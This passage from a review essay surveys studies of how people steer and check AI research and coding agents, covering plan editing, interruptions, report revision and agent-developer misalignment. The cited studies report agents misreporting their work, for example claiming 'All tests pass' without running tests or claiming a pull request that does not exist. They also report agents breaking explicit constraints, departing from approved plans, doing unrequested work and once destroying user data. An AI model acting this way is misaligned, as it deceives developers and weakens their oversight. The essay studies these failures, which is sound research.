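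Knowing when participants edited steps would help too. They could run a step, look at its output and edit the step afterwards, so accepting it at first may only have meant that they were willing to try it. Feng and colleagues note that participants saw the agent's actions as low-effort and easy to correct. The published counts don't separate edits made before a step ran from those made after it. If most came afterwards, participants were using the results to review the plan, which is sensible when a step takes seconds but less so when an agent works for ten minutes before showing anything.

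The same doubt applies to the Gemini users who press start. They may be satisfied with the plan, or they may find it easier to judge the report.

### A week of use on real projects

Seven of the 16 participants then used Cocoa on their own research for seven days. The researchers asked them to spend at least 90 minutes with it in total and interviewed them at the end.

Participants now assigned more steps to themselves, keeping strategic decisions, close reading, experiments and the central ideas of their projects. One participant had the agent find important literature, added material from their own interview notes, and then had the agent propose interventions based on both. Another often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main innovation. Nobody had done it before, the participant explained, "so I don't trust the agent".

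This change suggests that people in the laboratory accepted the agent's help partly because of the setting. Feng and colleagues think participants had learned what the agent could do and had more time to consider which work they wanted to keep. But the seven had volunteered to continue, and the paper doesn't report how many steps they assigned to themselves, so we don't know how large the change was.

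The right division of work also depended on the stage of the project. The participant with the interview notes said they would have given the agent more steps if they had still been exploring the topic. All seven considered Cocoa especially helpful for finding and combining literature. One estimated that summarizing 20 papers would take them a day, while Cocoa needed about a minute. The study didn't check how good such summaries were.

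The best length for a plan also varied. Participants liked seeing a full plan for a literature review, where the steps are predictable. When brainstorming, a few preferred to decide on one step at a time because they couldn't know the next one until they saw a result. Some wanted to keep old steps after changing direction, but Cocoa replaced them. Participants also wanted to see which information the agent was using. Cocoa drew on their earlier plans when it wrote a new one but didn't show this, and one participant couldn't tell whether it did.

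All the participants worked in or near computer science, but research agents have a much wider range of users. Fan and colleagues used a language model to sort more than 150,000 requests to Qwen DeepResearch by topic, and it classified 37.3 percent as science and technology and 17.2 percent as economy and business. A doctoral student who has worked on a project for years can often recognize a bad search step immediately, but someone researching an unfamiliar market may not, and would probably get less from an editable plan.

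### Whether better questions produce better reports

Fan and colleagues also examined the clarifying questions that Qwen DeepResearch asked before it started. They used a language model's ratings and human evaluation, and found that better questions tended to go with better reports. But they don't say how strong the correlation was, how many questions they examined or what they counted as a good question. Half of the eight authors worked at Alibaba, the company that makes Qwen.

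Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that the questions improved the reports. Some requests make it easier both to ask good questions and to write a good report. If the developer writes that the shop sends 50,000 messages a month and has customers in Germany, the agent can ask a precise question about where to store the data, but it can also write a better report without asking anything. A model trained on a lot of text about mail services may also ask better questions about them and interpret the sources better. Raters could add to the correlation if they reward polished writing in both the questions and the reports.

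An experiment could rule out most of these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign the same set of requests to receive good questions, poor questions or none, then have raters judge the reports without knowing which version they came from. The researchers could also give the agent the same information without any questions. If those reports were just as good, the benefit would come from the information, and users could get the same benefit by writing a fuller request.

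*Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) comes closer to this design. It compared several methods of clarifying a request by giving the refined requests to the same two research agents, one from OpenAI and one open-source. Because the agents stayed the same, differences between the reports are more likely to come from the refinement. With OpenAI's agent, one method, G-STEER, produced reports that fitted the user better than those from a method that asked questions and rewrote the request. G-STEER's reports had the second-highest score for general quality.

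This is better evidence than a correlation, but it is about whole methods, which can differ in more than the quality of their questions. A method may also do better because it asks more questions. Each agent wrote only one report per method and request, so some differences in individual cases could be due to chance.

The study usefully separates fit from general quality. Fan and colleagues' framework rates quality by how comprehensive, coherent, clear and insightful a report is. A report that recommends an American mail service could score well on all of these and still be useless to a shop that must store its data in Europe. Clarifying questions may help most with this kind of problem, which general quality scores can easily fail to reflect.

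Each question takes time and effort to answer, so more questions aren't always better. *IDRBench* (2026), a set of tests for research agents that interact with users, instructs a model to weigh this burden before asking. The model may then ask at most two questions, each about a central part of the research. The instructions also state that a well-targeted question often saves more effort than it takes to answer, but this is an assumption of the test, not a result. It is plausible for the question about data storage, because the answer could rule out many services before the agent reads about them. A question about whether to sort the final table by price could wait until the report is finished.

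## Changing a research agent's course during the run and after the report

Suppose the shop's developer approves a plan to compare mail services, then remembers ten minutes into the run that the company must store customer data in Europe. They can interrupt the agent, if the product allows it, or wait for the report and ask for corrections. People who have tried interrupting research agents like being able to do so, but there is little evidence that it improves the report. It is better documented that agents often damage other parts of a finished report when asked to change it.

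### Why a long run is hard to redirect

*Interaction As Intelligence Part 1* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement as "input-wait-output", in which the user sends a request, typically waits 5 to 30 minutes, and gets a report. The wait is long enough for users to go and do something else, and they can't redirect the run while they aren't watching it.

Early choices also shape later ones. The agent's first search might find an article that ranks ten American mail services. The agent then reads those companies' price pages, looks for reviews and builds its comparison around them. By the time the developer remembers the data requirement, the agent may have no suitable services to compare and have to search again.

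People who do stay to watch may not see the problem. For Pan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InterDeepResearch*, eight frequent users of commercial research agents each ran a task in their preferred tool and said when they would want to step in. The researchers identified three difficulties:

- **Unclear process:** The tools displayed few details of what the agent was searching for or reading. Participants also struggled to judge its overall progress or see how one step depended on another.
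- **Little timely steering:** One participant sometimes noticed the agent moving away from what they expected but couldn't step in, and had to "watch helplessly" as it went on.
- **Material that is hard to navigate:** To check a conclusion, participants had to find the right source and then the right passage within it.

All eight participants wanted to steer the agent during the run, but they may want more control than the many Gemini users who start the research without editing the plan. Two of the eight had helped develop such systems, and the researchers had asked for a task in which participants would want to take part. The second difficulty also applies less widely now, because by November 2026 ChatGPT users could interrupt a run.

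### Stopping the agent and giving it new directions

Pan and colleagues then built a research agent, also called InterDeepResearch, that shows its work in three linked views. A chat-style list describes each action, a graph shows which actions used the results of earlier ones, and cards contain the search results, web pages and notes.

The developer could see in the graph that every service being compared came from the same American article. They could press the stop button, quote the list of services in a message, and tell the agent to look for companies that store data in Europe. The agent would continue with the material it had already collected. The developer could also select a sentence and ask where it came from, and a second agent would trace it back through the recorded steps to the supporting passage.

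The researchers tested the system with 15 frequent users of research agents. Each did one task from a prepared set and one of their own, then rated the system from 1 to 5.

| What participants rated | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Seeing what the agent was doing | 4.80 |
| Steering the research | 4.40 |
| Finding their way through the material | 4.27 |
| Satisfaction with the result | 4.47 |

Participants could steer the agent only by sending messages, and some wanted more direct control. One asked to delete earlier material so that the agent would stop using it, and another wanted to edit it.

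These ratings are good evidence that frequent users like this kind of control. They don't show that the control led to better research, because participants compared the system with other tools only from memory and the researchers didn't report checking the results for accuracy. One participant felt confident that the final report was truthful because they had gradually come to trust the agent while working with it. This confidence may be justified, since participants could trace claims to their sources. But watching an agent work could also make people trust a report more without making it more accurate.

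Pan and colleagues also report competitive scores on two sets of test questions. The agent answered these questions without a user, so the scores don't measure whether stopping and redirecting it helps.

### Pausing to edit the plan or files

*ResearStudio* (Yang and Weng, 2025) lets the user change the agent's working materials directly. One model writes the plan as a to-do file and another carries out its steps. The user can see the plan, the other files and a live record of the agent's actions.

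When the user presses pause, the software holds back all calls to the language models, which stops the agent. The user can then rewrite the plan, correct a data file or program, or run their own commands. If they change a file, the system updates the shared workspace and notifies the model that carries out the steps. The agent uses the changed version when the user resumes the run. The shop's developer could therefore remove the unsuitable services from the agent's list and add a step on data storage without explaining either change in a message. Cocoa also let researchers edit the plan and the results of its steps.

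ResearStudio's published test results come from GAIA, the question set that Mozannar and colleagues also used. Its average score is 70.91 percent in the paper's text but 69.70 percent in the table, compared with 67.36 percent for OpenAI's research agent. A third system, A-World, also scored 69.70 percent, so ResearStudio leads only if the higher figure is right.

Nobody intervened in these runs. The results suggest that an agent with these controls can still do well alone, but there is no evidence yet about how well people use the controls. Yang and Weng acknowledge that they haven't measured the benefit of human intervention, and they plan user studies. They expect the system to suit experts best, because users have to recognize subtle errors and constant monitoring can be tiring.

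### Whether intervention improves the result

Ye and colleagues built Deep Cognition, a research agent that users can pause at any time, and measured its accuracy with and without intervention on 22 difficult web-search questions in Chinese.

| Who could intervene | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Four people with graduate-level knowledge | 72.7% |
| Four people with middle-school-level knowledge | 45.5% |
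| Nobody | 40.9% |

The less knowledgeable group got only one more question right than the agent did alone, while the graduate-level group got seven more. Pausing an agent probably helps little if the person doesn't know what to tell it. However, the graduate-level participants didn't try the questions without the agent, so some of their gain may come from answers they could have found themselves. The groups were also very small.

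In a separate test, 13 graduate students spent up to 30 minutes using Deep Cognition on a question of their own and put the same question to three commercial agents. They tended to step in to clarify the question, supply sources they knew and redirect the browsing, but mostly left the agent alone while it summarized pages. They rated Deep Cognition well above Gemini for intervening during the run (4.69 out of 5, compared with 3.77). But they rated Gemini's reports higher for relevance (4.62 compared with 3.77) and coverage (4.46 compared with 4.00). The agents differed in many other ways, so this doesn't mean that intervention made the reports worse.

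*IDRBench* makes a larger comparison, but with a simulated user. Seven models each carried out 100 research tasks twice, once alone and once with the chance to ask for guidance. They could ask once during planning, up to three times during research and once before writing. Guidance improved the report in 74.4 percent of cases and made it worse in 19.9 percent.

A report counted as better if it was closer to a reference report, which the simulated user consulted to answer the agent's questions. The answers therefore always reflected a settled goal, while a real person may still be working out what they want. Even with this advantage, about one report in five got worse, so agents don't always ask useful questions or make good use of the answers.

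### What happens after the person leaves

If the developer mentions the data requirement at the start and then leaves, the agent has to take it into account without reminders. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much such facts affect a run in *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* They gave agents pairs of requests that differed in one fact about the user, with no further input. In one pair, a student asked for a two-week backpacking trip in Southeast Asia. Only the last sentence differed, describing the student as male in one request and female in the other.

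The main comparison used 110 pairs from 24 tasks, with agents from five model families. A language model judged whether each search request and final recommendation reflected one version of the fact, the other, both or neither. The model was not told which version the agent had received. The researchers turned these judgments into a score, where 1 means the two runs differed completely in the expected direction and 0 means no difference on average.

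The score was 0.15 for search requests (95 percent confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24) and 0.83 for final recommendations (0.72 to 0.92). The user's circumstances therefore clearly affected what the agents recommended but were much harder to see in their searches. In an earlier exploratory part of the study, agents with different facts about the user looked into the same broad subquestion in 363 of 390 comparisons, though they often divided their searches differently.

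The result suggests that a list of searches is a poor guide to whether the agent has taken a requirement into account, although the two scores aren't on a common scale and one search seldom needs to reflect everything about a user. The developer might see no search that mentions Europe and interrupt an agent that was going to recommend a European service anyway. The agent could also recommend a suitable service after doing very little research into where the company stores its data. The study didn't measure how well the evidence supported the recommendations.

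Someone who waited for a draft before commenting would usually have missed the chance to influence the research behind it. In the main study, 86 runs included both searching and a saved draft, and in 84 of them the agent saved its first draft only after its last search.

The evidence for the model's judgments is weak. The model reached a usable judgment on the final recommendations for only 62.7 percent of the pairs. The surviving human check covers just 13 items, and the two main reviewers agreed on 61.5 percent of them. Liu and colleagues scaled up the results for these 13 to give totals for 312 items, which add no evidence. All the tasks were in Chinese, and many runs were short.

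### How researchers limit the tool and check its work

People can also avoid having to redirect an agent by leaving it fewer decisions. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) observed 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, who thought aloud as they explored literature and developed research questions. They used Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citations and similarity, and Elicit, which summarizes papers and answers questions about them. Participants worked in short steps, so they had more chances to change direction than someone waiting for a long report.

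Ten of the 15 valued AI for supporting tasks, such as summarizing a body of work or keeping track of decisions. Nine kept the central judgments for themselves, including which work was relevant and correct. One didn't rely on AI to form research questions or find sources for an argument. In the mail-service request, a similar division of work would have the agent collect prices while the developer chooses which companies to consider.

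All 15 participants found ways to compensate for not knowing how the tools selected and combined their sources. They commonly trusted papers by authors they recognized, and otherwise looked at the methods, citation counts and where the paper had appeared. Eight repeatedly checked details such as names, years and citations by hand. Another participant compared the error bars in a plot with those from their own projects. One participant explained why checking that a source exists isn't enough: "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection."

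Most of these checks depend on knowledge of the field. A newcomer can confirm that a paper exists but may not notice that it's irrelevant, and the shop's developer may not know which review sites take money from mail companies. Even an expert who recognizes an author has to check that the paper supports the claim.

The study is better evidence of which checks researchers use than of how often they use them. The study team chose the tools and tasks, and explaining every decision aloud may have made participants more careful. Gautam and colleagues write in their discussion that participants consistently checked every output, but they count only eight people as having repeatedly verified outputs manually.

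### Revising a finished report

After receiving the report, the developer can ask the agent to revise it, start a new run with a more detailed request, or edit the text by hand.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, tested the first option with five research agents. The agents wrote reports on questions for which experts had listed what a good answer should contain. A language model then played the user and asked for one item that was missing or incomplete. The agents fully supplied the requested item more than 90 percent of the time, but on average, 31 percent of the items covered in the first report were weaker or missing in the revision. Requests about format alone still damaged 21 percent.

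A developer who asks for a section on data storage may get it but lose a useful warning about prices. They could easily overlook this if they read only the new section.

A language model also judged what each report covered, so some of the apparent losses may come from inconsistent judging. This probably doesn't explain most of them. One agent damaged 38.6 percent of the items after a specific request for content, but 8.5 percent when the user told it only to reflect on the report and revise it. Inconsistent judging should have affected both figures about equally.

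With OpenAI's agent, the share of cited claims that their sources supported also fell by 10 to 17 percentage points after a request for content, depending on the set of questions. Further requests could also undo earlier corrections. After three rounds of revision, Perplexity's agent satisfied only 66 percent of all the user's requests.

When another model first turned the request into a step-by-step edit plan, the share of items that OpenAI's agent damaged fell from 29.6 to 16.1 percent. Handing the revision to a separate model reduced the share to 10.7 percent, but neither method stopped the citations from getting worse. The agents also did less damage when one message asked for several changes, so it makes sense to collect corrections and send them together. Chen and colleagues mostly used smaller models, such as o4-mini, so stronger ones may preserve more, but the simulated requests were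 also clearer and more specific than real ones often are.

The evidence on starting a new run is indirect, because none of these studies compared it with revising the same report. The study by Liu and colleagues used paired requests that differed in one fact, as if a user had changed that fact and run the request again, and the recommendations usually changed to match. A new run can also search for services that the first one never considered. But the user has another long wait, and the new report may leave out good material from the old one.

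Correcting an error by hand leaves the rest of the report intact, but the person has to find both the error and the correct information. The users Pan and colleagues interviewed found it cumbersome to trace claims to their sources. Gautam and colleagues describe how researchers check such material, but not how long the checks take or how many errors remain.

The best choice probably depends on how much of the research the mistake affected. A wrong price is easy to fix by hand. If the report lacks a section, the developer can ask for one and compare the new version with the old. The forgotten data requirement is a better reason for a new run, because it changes which companies the agent should have looked at.

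## How people discover that the agent's steps differ from what they intended

Before people can correct an agent, they have to notice that one of its steps isn't what they wanted. How hard this is depends partly on how the difference arose. In the password reset, the difference could arise in three ways.

The agent may misread the request when it writes the plan. For example, a developer wants a shop's customers to reset their own passwords, but the agent proposes a page where the shop's staff choose a new password and email it to the customer. The developer can see this by reading the plan before the agent writes any code.

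The plan may leave a substep open, as "Send the reset email" leaves open the choice of mail library.

The agent may also depart from an approved plan. Suppose the plan is to send the email through the existing mail service, but the agent gets an error from that service and installs a new library to get around it. The developer thought the plan had settled how the email would be sent, so they have little reason to check.

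When an agent does something the developer didn't intend, it may have departed from the plan or filled in a substep the plan left open. Both can produce the same diff, so the developer has to go back to the plan to tell which happened. This matters because a more detailed plan could have prevented the problem only if the substep had been left open.

### What developers objected to in 20,574 sessions

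In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public repositories for what they call misalignment between developers and agents. Most of the sessions came from the export tool that also supplied the chats for *Programming by Chat*. Another 5,785 came from SWE-chat, a public collection of command-line sessions that developers had agreed to share. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026.

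The researchers counted an episode only if the developer corrected the agent or objected in the chat. GPT-5.4 read each session and proposed 29,896 episodes, with quotations as evidence. In a second pass, the same model discarded almost half of them, often because the developer hadn't objected or because the log didn't show what the agent had done. Two researchers checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93 percent of those 200 genuine.

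The model then labelled what went wrong in each episode. The examples in the table are invented.

| What went wrong | Share of episodes | How it might look in the password reset |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | It adds a library after the developer ruled out new ones |
| It misread the developer's intent | 27.0% | It builds a page for staff instead of customers |
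| It misreported its own work | 22.6% | It reports that the reset works, but no email arrives |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.8% | The link in the email leads to an error page |
| It misdiagnosed a problem | 11.6% | It blames the mail service for a bug in the shop's code |
| It did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | It also redesigns the login page |
| It ran a faulty command | 2.9% | It runs the tests in the wrong folder |

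The shares add up to more than 100 percent because about 30 percent of the episodes had more than one label.

These categories don't correspond neatly to the three sources of divergence. When an agent misread intent, it had usually interpreted an unclear request in a plausible way. For example, one developer asked for pagination and got a page that kept loading more items as they scrolled. In 44 percent of these episodes, the developer had left out something important, so the category mixes misread requests with open substeps. The broken constraints category covers violations of instructions given at any point in the session, and the researchers didn't separate out instructions that were part of an approved plan.

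In 90.5 percent of episodes, the only harm to the developer was extra effort or lost trust. Another 8.4 percent caused damage that was easy to reverse, such as a broken build. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07 percent, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of these, the agent changed a login system's settings, which destroyed user data, and then proposed changes that would have done so again. However, wasted effort and minor damage are hard to tell apart. In a check of 100 episodes, the model's severity rating matched the researchers' agreed rating only 64 percent of the time.

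Only 1,504 episodes, or 9.3 percent, had a resolution visible in the logs. In 91.5 percent of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. In 5.5 percent the developer took over, and in 3.0 percent the agent corrected itself. It is unclear whether the other episodes ended well, since developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm a success.

Agents may correct themselves more often than this suggests, because the study counted only episodes that included an objection or correction. If the agent had removed the new mail library before the developer complained, the study would normally have missed it.

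The same rule also affects the other results, because it leaves out divergences that developers didn't notice or that they fixed without comment. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that developers are more likely to complain about some problems than others. A developer who has just ruled out new libraries will probably object when the agent adds one, but may quietly fix a small bug. Broken constraints may therefore rank first partly because people readily notice and complain about them. The low rate of serious damage also excludes damage that nobody had discovered by the end of the session.

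Developers who used agents in a code editor raised more problems per message than those who used command-line agents (0.132 episodes compared with 0.051). Command-line agents may depart from what users intended less often, or their users may see less of what the agents do. When command-line agents did cause damage, it more often extended beyond the code, for instance to the wrong branch of a project or a live website. The two groups also used different agents for different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interface.

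Episodes per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken constraints made up a growing share of episodes. The share involving misreported work also grew overall, but the increase wasn't statistically significant within either kind of tool.

### How closely agents follow a plan

Researchers can study departures from a plan without relying on complaints by giving an agent a known plan and comparing its actions with that plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) did this with 21,120 runs of an agent called SWE-agent on real software issues, using four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small). SWE-agent's standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests. They compared this plan with seven alternatives.

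| Plan setting | What happened |
|---|---|
| Standard plan | Devstral-small usually kept to the order, while the other models often skipped reproducing the bug |
| No plan | Agents still carried out parts of the standard plan but solved fewer issues |
| Reproduction removed | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini often reproduced the bug anyway |
| Validation removed | GPT-5 mini solved far fewer issues |
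| Existing tests added at the start and end | DeepSeek-V3 had trouble fitting them in and solved fewer issues |
| Summary of changes added | Little changed, except that DeepSeek-R1 solved far fewer issues |
| Patch moved before reproduction | Devstral-small still tended to reproduce the bug first |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | All four models solved more issues |

The researchers scored each run on three measures. The first two are the share of the plan's phases that the agent carried out and the share it carried out in the right order. The third falls below 1 if the agent adds phases that aren't in the plan. The overall score is the cube root of their product. For example, an agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has completed two of the plan's four phases in order and added none, so it scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, or 0.63 overall.

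Even when the agent received a reminder of the plan every five steps, average scores ranged from 0.42 for DeepSeek-R1 on issues it failed to solve to 0.92 for Devstral-small on issues it solved. Liu and colleagues think the models fall back on ways of working learned in training. They also suggest that the plan affects the model less as file contents and error messages accumulate in its input.

Departing from the plan wasn't always harmful. GPT-5 mini tended to skip reproducing the bug on easier issues, where the description probably contained enough information to find it. In some cases, an agent with the standard plan wrote an incorrect test for the bug and kept trying to make it pass, while the same model without a plan skipped the test and fixed the bug. For only two of the four models, runs that solved the issue followed the standard plan significantly more closely than runs that didn't.

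These results are a good reason not to treat an approved plan as a record of what the agent did. But the plan in the experiment was part of the tool's built-in instructions, and no user had read or approved it. Agents might follow a plan differently if a user had just approved it. The four phases are also so broad that an agent could install the new mail library while patching the code and still get a perfect score, even if the developer had wanted it to use the existing service.

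### What the closing summary leaves out

When an agent finishes, it usually writes a message about what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these messages with the agents' stated plans and action logs in 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat. SWE-chat also supplied more than a quarter of the sessions in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, so the two studies aren't independent.

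On average, the agent's final message referred to 9.4 percent of its actions. Sessions had a median of 59 actions, while the messages had a median of four claims. Much of this omission is sensible, because nobody would want a summary that listed every file the agent opened. But the developer can't assume that a choice was unimportant just because the message doesn't mention it.

The researchers compared the plan, log and message by sorting the contents of each into six types of action, such as reading files, writing files and running commands. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, an average of 27.7 percent of the planned steps had no match in the log. The further an agent's actions departed from its plan, the more its final message tended to resemble the plan rather than the actions (a rank correlation of 0.55). A developer who checks the message against the plan could therefore find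 that the two match even though the agent did something else.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared sequences of actions and didn't count how many messages openly mentioned a change of plan, so their results don't show that agents hide their departures. Labelling errors could also contribute to the correlation. Suppose an agent plans to run tests, runs them and accurately reports doing so, but the researchers' rules misclassify the test command in the log. The agent will appear to have departed from its plan, and its message will appear to match the plan instead of the log. The six action types are also too coarse to distinguish one mail library from another.

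The researchers also used a language model to estimate how many claims in the messages lacked support in the log. It agreed with a human check of 99 claims only 56 percent of the time, and its errors usually favored the agent, so they drew no conclusion from its figure. In one of the claims checked by hand, an agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching through the test files without running any tests. In another, an agent wrote that it had created a pull request, but the log contained no command that would have done so.

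### Where a developer can notice the difference

The developer in the online shop has several chances to notice the new mail library or another divergence.

| Where the developer looks | What they could notice | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan text | A page for staff instead of customers | The library, if the step is only "Send the reset email" |
| Live output | The command that installs the library | The existing service, which the agent never opened |
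| Diff | The library's name in the changed files | Whether the agent departed from the plan, unless they compare the two |
| Failing test | An email that the shop never sends | The library, if the email arrives |
| Closing summary | The library, if the agent mentions it | Choices that the agent left out |
| Later use | Failed deliveries that don't appear in the team's usual records | Why the agent chose the library |

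The live output and the diff contain more detail than the plan, but the developer has to pick out the important line from many routine ones. Later use can expose problems that every earlier check missed. In one session that Tang and colleagues studied, a developer asked the agent to confirm that a feature was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten tasks were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

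A project's own tests can easily miss a broken requirement because they reveal only the problems that someone wrote them to catch. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) created 500 changes to software projects that each altered a documented behavior without causing any existing test to fail. Because they designed the changes to pass, the number doesn't indicate how often agents make such changes.

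Live output can be hard to follow when the screen changes quickly. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), 22 people watched recordings of Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites. One panel showed the agent's written plan and another showed its actions. Most participants moved their attention between the two, though some relied on the plan alone. The eight who described switching back and forth often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen participants said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

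Participants often saw only the option the agent selected. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Similarly, a developer could watch an agent install a mail library and not think of the service the shop already has.

Watching the agent still helped participants avoid some of the websites' manipulative designs, such as settings that shared their data by default. In 10 of the 16 tasks, participants avoided these designs more often when supervising the agent than when working alone, and in two they avoided them less often. They often avoided the designs by ending the task when the agent behaved unexpectedly, without recognizing the manipulation. Similarly, a developer may stop an agent because an unfamiliar name appears on the screen and only then work out what is wrong.

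The evidence on missed actions comes from participants' own accounts. The researchers didn't count how many actions participants missed or test an interface with a single panel. Participants also watched the agent do shopping and similar web tasks, so developers following an agent's work in a familiar project may miss more or fewer actions.

### Choices the agent never pointed out

Sun and colleagues also studied important choices that agents made without asking the user to confirm them. They selected 100 Python sessions from SWE-chat in which the user later objected to such a choice. In their illustrative example, the agent's cleanup at the end of a session could delete data the user wanted to keep.

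The researchers cut off each record just before the user's objection, then asked eight language models to identify the choice, explain its effect on the task and cite the evidence. Human reviewers had confirmed that one or two items from the record, such as a paragraph of the agent's text or a command with its result, were enough to support each answer. But those items could be hard to find because the records averaged about 54,000 tokens.

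With the original record, the models cited at least one of the right items in 34 to 55 percent of sessions. Three of the models averaged 66.7 percent on the shortest third of the records but 42.2 percent on the longest third.

The researchers then reorganized the record to group each user request with the actions and replies that followed from it. This raised every model's success rate by 3 to 12 percentage points, to between 37 and 61 percent.

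The improvement is plausible because reviewers usually can't recognize a consequential choice from a single line. To recognize the new mail library as a problem, a reviewer would need to see both its installation in the log and the existing service in the code. Reviewers still couldn't learn the team's reason for using only one service from a rearranged record if the team never wrote that reason down.

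These sessions also contain only choices that a user eventually noticed and disliked. The researchers tested whether models could find those choices sooner, but not whether the models' findings would help people review an agent's work. In five demonstrations with research tasks, they added a review tool to Codex, and Codex then told the user about problems it hadn't otherwise mentioned. For instance, a check of an outside service had passed because the agent reused a saved response instead of contacting the service. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate the tool, so the cases don't show how often it would work.

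Developers would like agents to be more open about such choices. Wu and colleagues asked what would lead developers to give agents more autonomy, and in 35 percent of the answers they analyzed, developers wanted agents to show what they do and why, ask instead of guessing, or communicate candidly.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a tool that tries to raise these choices before the agent writes the code. It asks the programmer design questions, saves the answers in an editable list, and turns each answer into a set of tests. In a study of 14 programmers, the researchers found that organizing the work around decisions kept the programmer and the agent in agreement during the design. If such a tool asked the shop's developer which mail service to use, it could create a test that fails whenever the code uses another one. The new library would then fail that test even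 though the reset email arrives.

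## When people interrupt or correct the agent

A developer who disagrees with what an agent is doing can stop it immediately, or let it finish and then ask for a change. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that developers did one or the other in about half of their exchanges with Claude Code. They objected afterwards about ten times as often as they interrupted.

### Five ways to intervene

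| Form | Case from SWE-chat | In the password reset |
|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | A user asked for changes to a README file, but the agent began running installation commands. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. | The developer halts the agent as it installs the library |
| Correction | A user pointed out a data field that the agent had overlooked | "Use our existing mail service" |
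| Rejection | A user reverted the agent's work and asked for a completely different approach | "Take that library out again" |
| Failure report | The agent reported a successful fix, and the user replied with a screenshot of the feature still broken | "The email never arrives" |
| Change of requirements | A user first wanted to hide a command, then decided to remove it entirely | "Let customers log in with an emailed link instead" |

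A developer may ask for new work because the requirements changed, even though the agent did exactly what they had asked. Baumann and colleagues count these requests as corrections, so their figures on pushback don't measure how often agents make mistakes. Complete changes of goal were fairly rare, though. A language model classified the user as a "mind changer" in 4.6 percent of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and in 8.0 percent of the others.

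Developers can also redirect an agent without stopping it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a message sent while the agent is working waits in a queue until the running tool calls finish. Interrupting the agent discards the rest of the turn, and the agent may have to repeat some work. A queued message is enough to change the expiry time of the reset link. Stopping the agent makes more sense if it is about to build the whole feature around the wrong mail library.

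### How often developers push back

The sessions in SWE-chat come from developers who use Entire.io, a tool that records agent sessions and links them to commits, and who chose to publish the records in public GitHub repositories. The first release, in April 2026, contained about 6,000 sessions from 205 repositories. By September, the dataset had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 707 repositories, with 229,000 user messages and 2 million tool calls. The rates below come from the Claude Code sessions in the September version.

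Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, where a turn runs from a user's message to the end of the agent's response. They pushed back in their next message after 45.7 percent of turns. The agent stopped to ask a question in only about 3 percent of turns. These rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, and users pushed back about equally often whether the agent wrote all, some or none of the committed code.

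The pushback rate is less certain than the interruption rate because a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, classified the messages. The researchers compared its labels with their own on 100 messages. The labels agreed on whether a message was pushback in 79 cases, and on the type of message in 67. The true rate could therefore be well above or below 46 percent, depending on whether the model more often missed pushback or mislabeled other messages as pushback.

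Pushback depends partly on what users can see. When Baumann and colleagues grouped messages by topic, work on visual interfaces had one of the highest pushback rates, at 74 percent. Agents may be worse at this work, but developers can also see at a glance that a button is in the wrong place. They might complain several times about the layout of the password reset page and never about the mail library behind it.

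In 14.7 percent of the turns that developers interrupted, the agent's last action was to leave plan mode, although leaving plan mode made up only 0.1 percent of all its actions. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often redirect the agent after it finishes planning and before it changes any code. If the log also records a refusal in the plan approval menu as an interruption, many of these interruptions may simply be rejected plans.

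The sample consists of early adopters working on public code, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. The sample also misses some of the worst sessions, because a developer who abandons the agent's output entirely may never commit the log.

### Why people interrupt and why agents stop

Anthropic examined the reasons in its February 2026 study of Claude Code, using 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns.

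| Why people interrupted | Share | Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
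| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To request passwords or other access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only about a third of the interruptions clearly involved a correction or missing information. A developer who stops the agent to run the tests themselves may be happy with its work.

Claude assigned these reasons, and the researchers merged and renamed some of the groups without being able to read the sessions. Claude's labels are especially doubtful when the agent stopped on its own. If Claude asked which mail service to use because it had failed to find the existing one, it might later label the developer's request as incomplete.

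Anthropic also found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. In SWE-chat, people interrupted more often than the agent asked. The two teams may have counted questions differently. SWE-chat's example of a question uses a built-in tool that presents the user with options, so its count may leave out questions the agent wrote in ordinary replies. Anthropic had Claude judge why each turn ended, which could include both kinds of question.

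### Whether experienced users monitor more actively

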